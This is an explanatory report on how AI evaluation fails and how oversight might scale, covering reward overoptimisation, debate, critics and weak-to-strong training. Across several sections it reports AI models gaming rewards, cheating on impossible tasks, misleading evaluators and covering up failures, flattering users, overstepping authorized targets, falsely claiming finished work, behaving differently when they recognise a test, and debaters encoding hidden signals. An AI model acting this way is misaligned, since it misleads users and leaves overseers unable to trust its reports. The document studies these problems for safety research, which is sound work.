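Real AI judges have similar faults. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge that tended to approve answers containing a phrase that sounded like the start of reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In a medical study with a weak judge, the model did not deserve 39% of the criteria that the judge newly credited to it early in training, and this share later grew to 65%.

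Errors in an answer key are also systematic, but no phrase in a model's answer can trigger them. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a model's own wrong answers in the key. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower when a tenth of the key was wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of it was.

### Picking the best of N attempts

Developers can also use a score without training the model on it. The model makes N attempts, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This method is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much an imperfect score worsens the result.

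Measure quality and score in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be the correlation between them. If both follow a bell curve,

quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise,

where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the score. Picking the highest score therefore leaves the average noise at zero, and

expected gain in quality = r × expected highest score among N attempts.

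The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If scores track quality perfectly, picking the top-scoring output also raises quality by 1.77 standard deviations on average, but if the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, the gain is only 0.88.

| Attempts | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
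| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Extra attempts are a poor substitute for a better score. With r = 0.5, it would take nearly 3,000 attempts to match what a perfect score achieves with 16. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove the formula and approximate the number of attempts needed as N^(1/r²). For N = 16, this gives 65,536, but they warn that the approximation is a large overestimate when N is small.

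The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, that quality and score jointly follow a bell curve, and that the score is as informative about the best-looking attempts as about the rest. Real checks can do better or worse than it predicts. Reddy and Karmakar tested AI judges whose scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with quality, yet picking the highest-scored of 32 attempts achieved 74% of the possible gain, because the judges were good at ranking the top candidates. In an artificial programming task, picking by a score with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of the possible gain from 4,096 attempts.

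### When a higher score means worse work

Under these assumptions, more attempts always help, though more slowly when the score is poor. For quality to fall, the score must go wrong in particular among the attempts it ranks highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest score. Suppose the worst answer turns up once in 100 attempts and the other two are equally common:

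| Attempts | Average score of the chosen answer | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

With five attempts, the best answer usually gets the highest score, but with 500, the worst answer almost always appears and scores highest. This is overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. A developer who tested the score on ordinary answers would have found a correlation of 0.94 with quality and might have thought it safe to use.

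Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the humans and supplied the true score. Smaller reward models learned to imitate it from up to 90,000 comparisons, and GPT-3 models then optimised against the imitations. The true score first rose and then fell, both when they picked the best of N answers and when they trained the model. For picking the best of N, the gain followed

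gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly that improvement wears off. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 attempts and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

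They also showed that simple random noise in the score could not have caused the fall, for the same reason that the best-of-N formula never predicts one. They think the fall happened mainly because the chosen answers became unlike those the reward models had learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and strong optimisation will then favour answers that are far too long. Larger reward models withstood optimisation better. But because the experiment used a model in place of human judges, it left out any mistakes that real people would have made.

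Reddy and Karmakar found the same pattern using programs, whose quality can be measured exactly by running them. They scored short programs by surface features, such as which instructions appeared together. With one attempt, the chosen program got 8% of the test cases right. Quality peaked at around 512 attempts and fell back to 10% at 2,048. When they picked programs by running them, quality rose to 83%. In a second experiment with a richer programming language, the imperfect score levelled off but did not make quality fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also stresses that a fall isn't inevitable. For example, a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks them correctly.

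Developers can raise the peak by collecting more feedback, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true quality they could reach rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that trend continues, another improvement as large as the one between 600 and 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted some of the data about as well, and on that curve the same improvement would take 150 million. The pattern also held when the researchers added random noise that changed about a third of the labels. They did not test systematic errors in the labels, which more data would not remove.

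### When persuasion pays

A model can get a person to approve bad work by making it look good. Whether training encourages this depends on how much reward the model could have received for doing the task properly.

Suppose a reviewer accepts good work 90% of the time, ordinary bad work 30% of the time, and bad work written to persuade 70% of the time. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, the reviewer accepts it with probability

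0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.

A model that succeeds 60% of the time gets 66% of its honest work accepted. If it gave up on the task and wrote something persuasive instead, 70% would be accepted, so training pushes it towards persuasion. If it succeeds more than two thirds of the time, honest work is accepted more often. The model doesn't need to intend this, because training reinforces whichever kind of answer scores higher.

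The two-thirds threshold assumes that the model must choose one approach in advance. A model that can tell when it has failed has a better option, which is to try honestly and use persuasion only to cover up failures:

| Success rate of honest attempts | Honest attempt accepted | Persuasion alone accepted | Honest attempt with failures covered up, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 70% | 74% |
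| 60% | 66% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 84% | 70% | 88% |

Covering up mistakes earns the model extra reward at every success rate below 100%, but less as the model gets better at the task. The extra reward is 32 points in the top row and 4 in the bottom one. In general, it equals (1 − p) times the amount by which persuasion raises the reviewer's false acceptance rate. The incentive is strong only when both factors are large, so the danger is greatest on tasks that are hard for both the model and the reviewer. When the model nearly always gets a task right, it has little to cover up, even if people can't check the task. But when people can't check a task, they also have difficulty finding out how often the model succeeds.

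### Wen and colleagues' experiment and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human-style feedback makes people worse at judging its output. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of oversight-dependent training. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from reward models trained on human judgements. Another model wrote programs, and its reward came from the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied mostly on a few simple tests.

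The researchers then asked 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on votes for chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
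| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the trained models' work, but hardly any more of it was correct, so false acceptances rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and by 18.3 in programming. The reading model had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which faulty programs often passed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they had not become lazier.

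In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup may have caused much of this. The code cut each passage so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right.

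Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment that used the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing.

They also tried the newer model and prompts with the shortened passages. The model still learned almost nothing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the full passages explain most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the prompts stopped the decline. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they can't say whether people would still have accepted more wrong answers. They reran only one of the three experiments. They found that about a third of the programming problem descriptions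 had also been cut short, but did not measure the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They wanted to imitate people with little time, who can't check a long passage either. They also pointed out that many developers with limited computing power shorten texts, and said they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

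The reply is reasonable about the reward model but less convincing about the model itself. A real developer might well use a judge that hasn't read the passage, but would have little reason to hide the passage from the model answering questions about it. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people, but better evidence about the extreme case in the incentive example. The model was close to guessing and the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so persuasion was almost the only way to get more reward. When Chandna and colleagues made the task possible, the model learned to do the task.

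### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

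Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which looked good, and a small trial, in which users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The trial could not easily have exposed the problem, because it relied on users' approval, and people tend to approve of flattery. Readers' liking for long answers with many citations is a similar bias, but this one helped to change a product's behaviour.

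People noticed the flattery within days because it was obvious. They would have had more trouble noticing that the model's wrong answers had become more convincing, since users who believe an answer have no reason to complain about it.

### Impossible tasks

Developers now test directly for this kind of behaviour by giving models impossible tasks, such as programming problems with no honest solution. These tests are easy to mark because any apparent success must be a cheat. They also create the strongest incentive to cheat, since an honest attempt never succeeds.

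The rates below come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks.

| Impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | 24.0% | 13.3% |
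| Using a computer, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every test, but it still cheated on one in five impossible coding problems after being explicitly told not to. These are rates for impossible tasks, so they don't show how often the models cheat in ordinary use.

Models can also misreport what they have done. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a test in Anthropic's June system card in which Claude Fable 5 summarized coding work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The improvement is large, although Sonnet was also a smaller kind of model.

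OpenAI built a related test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Overstepping permission is different from faking a result, but in both cases the model does something forbidden when honest work is unlikely to succeed.

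A failure rate of zero in a test may not carry over to real use. OpenAI designed this test after a specific incident, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Models also sometimes work out that they are being tested. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded in 97.6% of runs in one such evaluation. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave when it sees no sign of one.

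## Helping people check work that is beyond them

A model has less to gain from hiding mistakes when reviewers catch more of them. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people judge work they could not judge unaided. Proof assistants do part of this for mathematics, but in other fields the help comes mostly from other AI models, which also make mistakes. An aid of this kind works if people judge more accurately with it than without it.

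### AI critics

A critic is a model that reads another model's work and lists possible errors. OpenAI trained an early one, CriticGPT, to review short programs written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into the programs and recorded what they had done. CriticGPT then quoted suspicious lines and commented on each. A reviewer could keep, edit or delete these comments and add others.

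CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also raised far more false alarms, flagging trivial matters and bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms, so they helped mainly by deleting bad comments.

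The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem, and some reviewers may have lowered a rating because the critique sounded convincing.

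In a more recent study, people reviewed default judgments, which courts issue against defendants who don't respond to a lawsuit. They checked each case against a list of requirements, such as whether the defendant had agreed to the debt. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that an AI assistant that cited its evidence raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut reviewing time by 26%. It also gives the gain as 6.0% of the original accuracy, which implies that accuracy rose from about 88% to 94% and errors fell by roughly half.

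People do worse when the helper is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so they often recognised a faulty assessment without changing their own rating.

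How an AI presents its advice can make a large difference to whether people catch its mistakes. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people who had to choose which legal provision applied to illegal online content. It compared conventional explanations with "evaluative" assistance, which sets out evidence for and against possible answers. When the AI was wrong, people's odds of choosing correctly were about 11 times higher with evaluative assistance. For someone who would otherwise be right 30% of the time, that would mean being right 82% of the time. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% range for the odds ratio is 4 to 28). People found it hardest to reject answers that were nearly right.

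Some criticisms are also much easier to confirm than others. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists commented on AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One AI reviewer noticed a physiologically impossible number, which anyone who knows the normal range can confirm. Another criticised a method for failing to beat existing accuracy, and it took an expert to point out that the aim may have been to come close to it with less computing.

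### Debate

The pixel game that 12 models tried to reproduce was an early demonstration of debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. In theory, the models can narrow a large dispute to a point small enough for the judge to settle.

Suppose one model gives £4.2 million as the total of 1,024 invoices, and a second model marks this as wrong. The first model must then give a total for each half of the pile, and the two must add up to that figure. If the figure is wrong, the total for at least one half is also wrong. The second model picks a half whose total is wrong, and the first model splits it again. After ten splits, the disagreement is about a single invoice, which the judge can read.

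Few real questions can be split so neatly, so in most experiments the debaters argue in writing for a few rounds. Researchers compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer and is right half the time. The first two studies below used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read, though they could show the judge short, verified quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, many of them from a university debating team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo.

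Two later studies asked people to answer factual questions before and after the help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o debate claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. The table shows how often human judges were right. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

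| Study | Unaided | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, stories, human debaters | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| 2024, stories, GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2025, COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o | 61% (adviser group), 63% (debate group) | 60% | 70% |
| 2026, science and technology, Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% (adviser group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

Debate did about ten points better each time, but the story experiments probably overstate its value for supervising capable models. The debaters' advantage in those experiments was access to a text that the judge couldn't see, and a verified quotation could often make up for that. People may struggle to follow a more capable model's argument even when they can see all the evidence. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no difference between debate and a single adviser.

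The 2026 result is weaker than it looks. Based on the percentages, 92 people appear to have judged a debate, and 58% of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Their accuracy started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to hold a false belief about the general topic. Debate corrected some of these beliefs but did not make people reliable. Groups did better when members voted after the debate and more confident votes counted for more. Their accuracy rose from 46% to 65%.

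The single adviser is also less reliable than real models, which are right more than half the time on most questions people ask them. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when the adviser was wrong. If judges responded the same way to a better adviser, one who was right more than about 70% of the time would bring their accuracy above the 70% they reached with debate. Debate is therefore most useful when people have little idea how much to trust the model.

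Debate may be even more useful in training. Khan and colleagues made arguments more persuasive by selecting the most persuasive of several attempts. AI judges became more accurate when both debaters improved this way, but less accurate when a single adviser did. Rewarding a single model for approval can teach it to mislead, but in a debate the opponent can win by exposing misleading arguments.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate by training models on a judge model's verdicts. One model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and the first replied before the judge decided. This reduced reward hacking, which is earning reward without doing the task properly. However, Carro and colleagues cite another experiment in which training against a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

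### Flaws that neither debater can find

The dispute over the invoices ended because the second model could identify which half was wrong. Suppose instead that a model supports a false conclusion with 100 plausible steps, one of which contains a subtle mistake. The opposing model can identify the conclusion as false but can't find the mistake. If the opponent challenges a step at random, the judge will find that step sound 99 times in 100. The judge can't accept the opponent's claim that there is a mistake somewhere on its own, because a dishonest opponent could make the same claim about a correct argument. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

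One proposed solution is prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into parts and a second estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the second model doesn't have to identify the exact flaw. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe its mathematical guarantee that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as a dishonest one, provided that the argument meets certain stability conditions. The guarantee offers little assurance about arguments that don't meet those conditions.

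Holland and colleagues' own result concerns debaters who win honestly. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe by choosing true evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict on the bridge but may also blame the maintenance crew, whose work nobody has examined.

They prove that this is possible in a formal model of debate. At each step a debater reports a probability, and the opponent can successfully object only if the report is too far off. Suppose the limit is five percentage points and the debater shifts every report by one point. No single report breaks the rules and the debater's chance of winning hardly changes, but over a thousand steps the shifts can add up to a clear signal about something else. Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent challenge the average error over many steps. Averaging over 100 steps would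 expose biases about a tenth the size of those a single-step check can catch, but the judge would have more to verify. The theorem measures how much extra information a debate can convey, but does not test whether people notice the signal or draw false conclusions from it.

### Splitting a task into parts

A person who can't check a whole piece of work may be able to check its parts. Suppose a model recommends a flood barrier because it would pay for itself within 30 years. The recommendation depends on four smaller answers:

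| Question | Model's answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What would the barrier cost? | £90 million | Ask builders for quotes |
| How much damage do floods cause in an average year? | £5 million | Add up 30 years of insurance claims |
| How much of that damage would the barrier prevent? | 80% | Have engineers judge what would have happened in each past flood |
| How much would it save over 30 years? | £120 million | Multiply 30 × 0.8 × £5 million |

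Four people could check these answers without any of them understanding the whole project, but the third question still needs judgement. If engineers assess it correctly 70% of the time, and the other three checks are each right 99% of the time, the chance that all four verdicts are right is 0.7 × 0.99³, or 68%. Splitting the work isolates the difficult question but doesn't make it easier. Small error rates also add up when there are many parts. With 20 checks that are each right 95% of the time, the chance that every verdict is right is only 36%.

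The parts can also share an assumption that nobody is assigned to check. Here the second and third answers both assume that future floods will resemble those of the past 30 years. If those years were unusually wet and the true average is £3 million, the barrier would save £72 million and not recover its cost in time. Everyone who compared an answer with the records would still find it correct. Someone has to review the whole argument to ask whether the records are a good guide to future floods, and splitting was meant to replace that kind of review.

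There is little direct evidence on whether splitting work into parts helps people check it. The nearest study here is *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), which showed 50 people a model's reasoning in six formats. Some formats began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, and another was a plain sequence of steps. Participants preferred the planned and divided formats, but they were better at detecting and locating planted errors in the plain one. They also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often in the formats they preferred. The problems took only about four steps, so dividing them may have added clutter without saving much effort. Each person also saw the whole solution, so the study did not test sharing the parts among several people.

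### Second models as checkers

A second model can check an answer by measuring how surprising it finds the words. In Gorbett and Jana (2026), *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, one model answers a question, and another reads the answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word:

surprise = exp(−average log probability of the words)

If the second model gave every word a probability of 50%, the surprise score would be 2. If it gave every word 1%, the score would be 100. A high score is a sign that the answer may be wrong, even if the first model was confident.

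Gorbett and Jana tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a randomly chosen wrong answer surprised the checking model more than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time, on average. The same comparison using the answering model's uncertainty about its own answers gave 59%, and guessing would give 50%. The signal was no better when the checker was much more accurate than the model it checked. Some of the best results came from pairing models of similar size from different families, which presumably make different mistakes.

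This didn't hold for TriviaQA, where models must answer without a list of options. Pairs with a large difference in accuracy scored 78%, compared with 59% for pairs with a small one. For one pair that differed in accuracy by only one point, the signal was worse than guessing. A checker of similar ability often lacked the same facts.

When models make the same mistakes, their agreement makes wrong answers look right. Suppose two models each answer ten of 100 questions wrongly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about one question, so at most one of the 82 answers they agreed on would be wrong. If they gave the same wrong answer to six questions, they would agree on 92 answers, six of them wrong. Someone who checked only the disagreements would then miss six of each model's ten mistakes.

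Groups of AI judges show a similar effect. Carro and colleagues had seven judges discuss a debate before giving their verdicts. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in mixed groups but lowered it slightly, from 51% to 48%, in groups of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the groups of copies, judges in the minority switched answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

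Gorbett and Jana never tested a checker that was less accurate than the model it checked, although that is the situation people face with the most capable models. They also didn't show the warnings to people.

### Solutions written to be checked

Developers can also train a model to make its work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with primary-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model wrote solutions, and a much smaller one learned to judge them. The large model earned reward for convincing the small one, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained a new small model on both kinds of solutions and repeated the process, so that each new checker had trained on more kinds of misleading solutions.

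People then had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the large model only to get right answers made its solutions long and eventually unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. After the model was trained with the checking game, people judged its helpful solutions about as well as the ones it wrote before any training, although it now solved more problems. In a pilot test with some design flaws, the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch.

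The game also lowered accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the earlier result at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. That lowers the odds that a solution is right from 4:1 to 1.5:1. By the formula for accepted work, the ratio s/f would have to increase by a factor of about 2.7 just to keep accepted solutions as reliable as before.

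Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to be easier to check, while keeping the answer. Their solver got 57.0% of problems right and the rewritten solutions got 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They suggest that the original method may have done worse partly because the model did not reason before writing its solution. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

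Ordinary training is unlikely to produce legible work by itself. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training only for correct answers produced the least legible reasoning of the methods it compared, as scored by a model. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reward models' scores reflect legibility only where it goes along with correctness, so training a model on those scores gives it little incentive to write clearly.

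A model's working may be easy to read and still not help people spot a wrong answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working. The difference could easily be chance, and these students were good enough at mathematics to check many answers for themselves. When AI models did the judging, the working behind wrong answers misled them more if it came from a stronger model.

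### Which aids have helped people

| Aid | Tested on people? | Tasks | Effect on people's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI critics and assistants | Yes | Short programs, court filings | More accurate, with some false alarms |
| Debate | Yes | Unseen stories, factual claims | More accurate than with an adviser who was wrong half the time |
| Splitting | Only as a way to lay out reasoning | Short reasoning problems | Worse at finding errors than with plain steps |
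| Second models' surprise | No | Knowledge tests, arithmetic | Unknown |
| Training for legibility | Yes, for the original method | Primary-school mathematics | Easier to check than after training for correctness alone |

AI judges are a poor substitute for people in these experiments. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. Results for prover-estimator debate, framing and rewritten solutions come from mathematics or from work with models, so researchers still need to test them on people.

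The positive results with people also come from tasks with known answers, because the researchers needed those answers to score the judges. None of the experiments tested whether an aid helps people choose a good research direction or infer from a model's behaviour in a laboratory how it would behave elsewhere. The COVID-19 claims were among the more contentious questions, and people still gave the wrong answer after 30% of the debates about them.

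## Training on checkable tasks and relying on generalisation

If people can't judge some kinds of work even with help, developers can leave that work out of training. They can instead train the model on tasks with good checks and rely on what it learns carrying over to the work they left out.

This approach works only if skill carries over to tasks that are hard to check. A model trained on proofs and code would have to notice a badly chosen control group in a drug trial, for example. Honesty and care have to carry over too, so that the model admits when it couldn't find the data it needed. An honest model with little skill would often say it doesn't know, which is disappointing but fairly safe, whereas a skilled but careless one could write a convincing assessment with a gap that nobody notices. Models can be skilled without being honest even in a field where they have had plenty of training,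 such as coding. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI test on impossible coding tasks in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished.

### Weak-to-strong training

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model can outperform a less capable supervisor. A small model stood in for the human supervisor. The researchers trained it on correct answers, then had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained a much larger model on those labels, and trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to set a performance ceiling. They hoped the larger model had already learned the task from its earlier training on text, so that the labels only had to indicate which task people wanted.

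The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the larger model reaches 72% when trained on the small model's labels, the share of the gap recovered is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A share of 0 means the larger model did no better than the small one, and 1 means the errors in the labels didn't lower its accuracy.

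The larger models nearly always beat their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task:

| Task | Share recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest models | Rewarding confidence: about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some closer pairs | Going through models of intermediate size |
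| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra practice on the text of the answers: 10 to 20 points more |

The last task matters most for training that depends on human oversight, because it is what a reward model does. It also had the worst results. The confidence method, which rewards the larger model for keeping its own answer when it disagrees with a label, made some results worse, particularly when the two models were close in size.

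A good score can also hide which errors remain. Suppose the supervisor in the example labels 100 yes-or-no questions, 60 of them correctly, and the larger model copies 54 of the right labels and 22 of the wrong ones. The model also correctly answers the other 18 questions the supervisor mislabelled, so it gets 72 right and 28 wrong. If the supervisor reviewed these answers, it would object to 24, of which 18 are correct, and approve 22 of the 28 errors. Burns and colleagues found this sort of copying. The larger models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and when the gap between model and supervisor was wide, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the model learned the supervisor's mistakes. The largest models, however, copied the fewest mistakes.

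Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Models learn much about how people think from human text, so human mistakes may be easier for them to copy than a small model's mistakes. The same text contains human-level answers to many of the tasks tested, but it can't contain answers that people couldn't produce.

### Supervising with weaker labels or none

Later theory supports the worry about copying. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the stronger model's performance. These limits depend mainly on the weak model's accuracy, how well its confidence matches that accuracy, and whether the stronger model is trained too much on the weak model's labels.

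Labels from a weak model can still be useful for training stronger ones. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters learned from 30% of a set of human preferences and labelled the rest. Larger models trained with the labels it was confident about scored 56.6% on average against a baseline that had been fine-tuned but not trained on preferences. Models trained on the human labels scored 53.9%. An AI model did the scoring, and the small model had learned from people, so this is mostly evidence that the small model smoothed out noise in human judgements.

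Some methods use no outside labels and instead look for a set of answers that fit together well according to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested such a method on a task the model could do far better than people. The method reached 80% accuracy, matching training on the correct answers, while human annotators reached 60%. However, the method can only find distinctions the model already makes, so it could not discover the researchers' secret preference for poems that mentioned the sun.

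That weakness is serious if the model separates statements more readily by some other feature than by whether they are true. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free methods and one method that learned to recognise truth from simple statements about which number is larger. When they asked which political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The methods also got worse when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be in a search for rare malicious code, and when some questions had no factual answer. No method was reliable on any of these problems, and combining methods helped only partly.

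### AI agents as the researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The task was again to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

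The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another leading one failed on coding. The team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The agents could submit answers for scoring any number of times, so they probably tuned their methods somewhat to the test.

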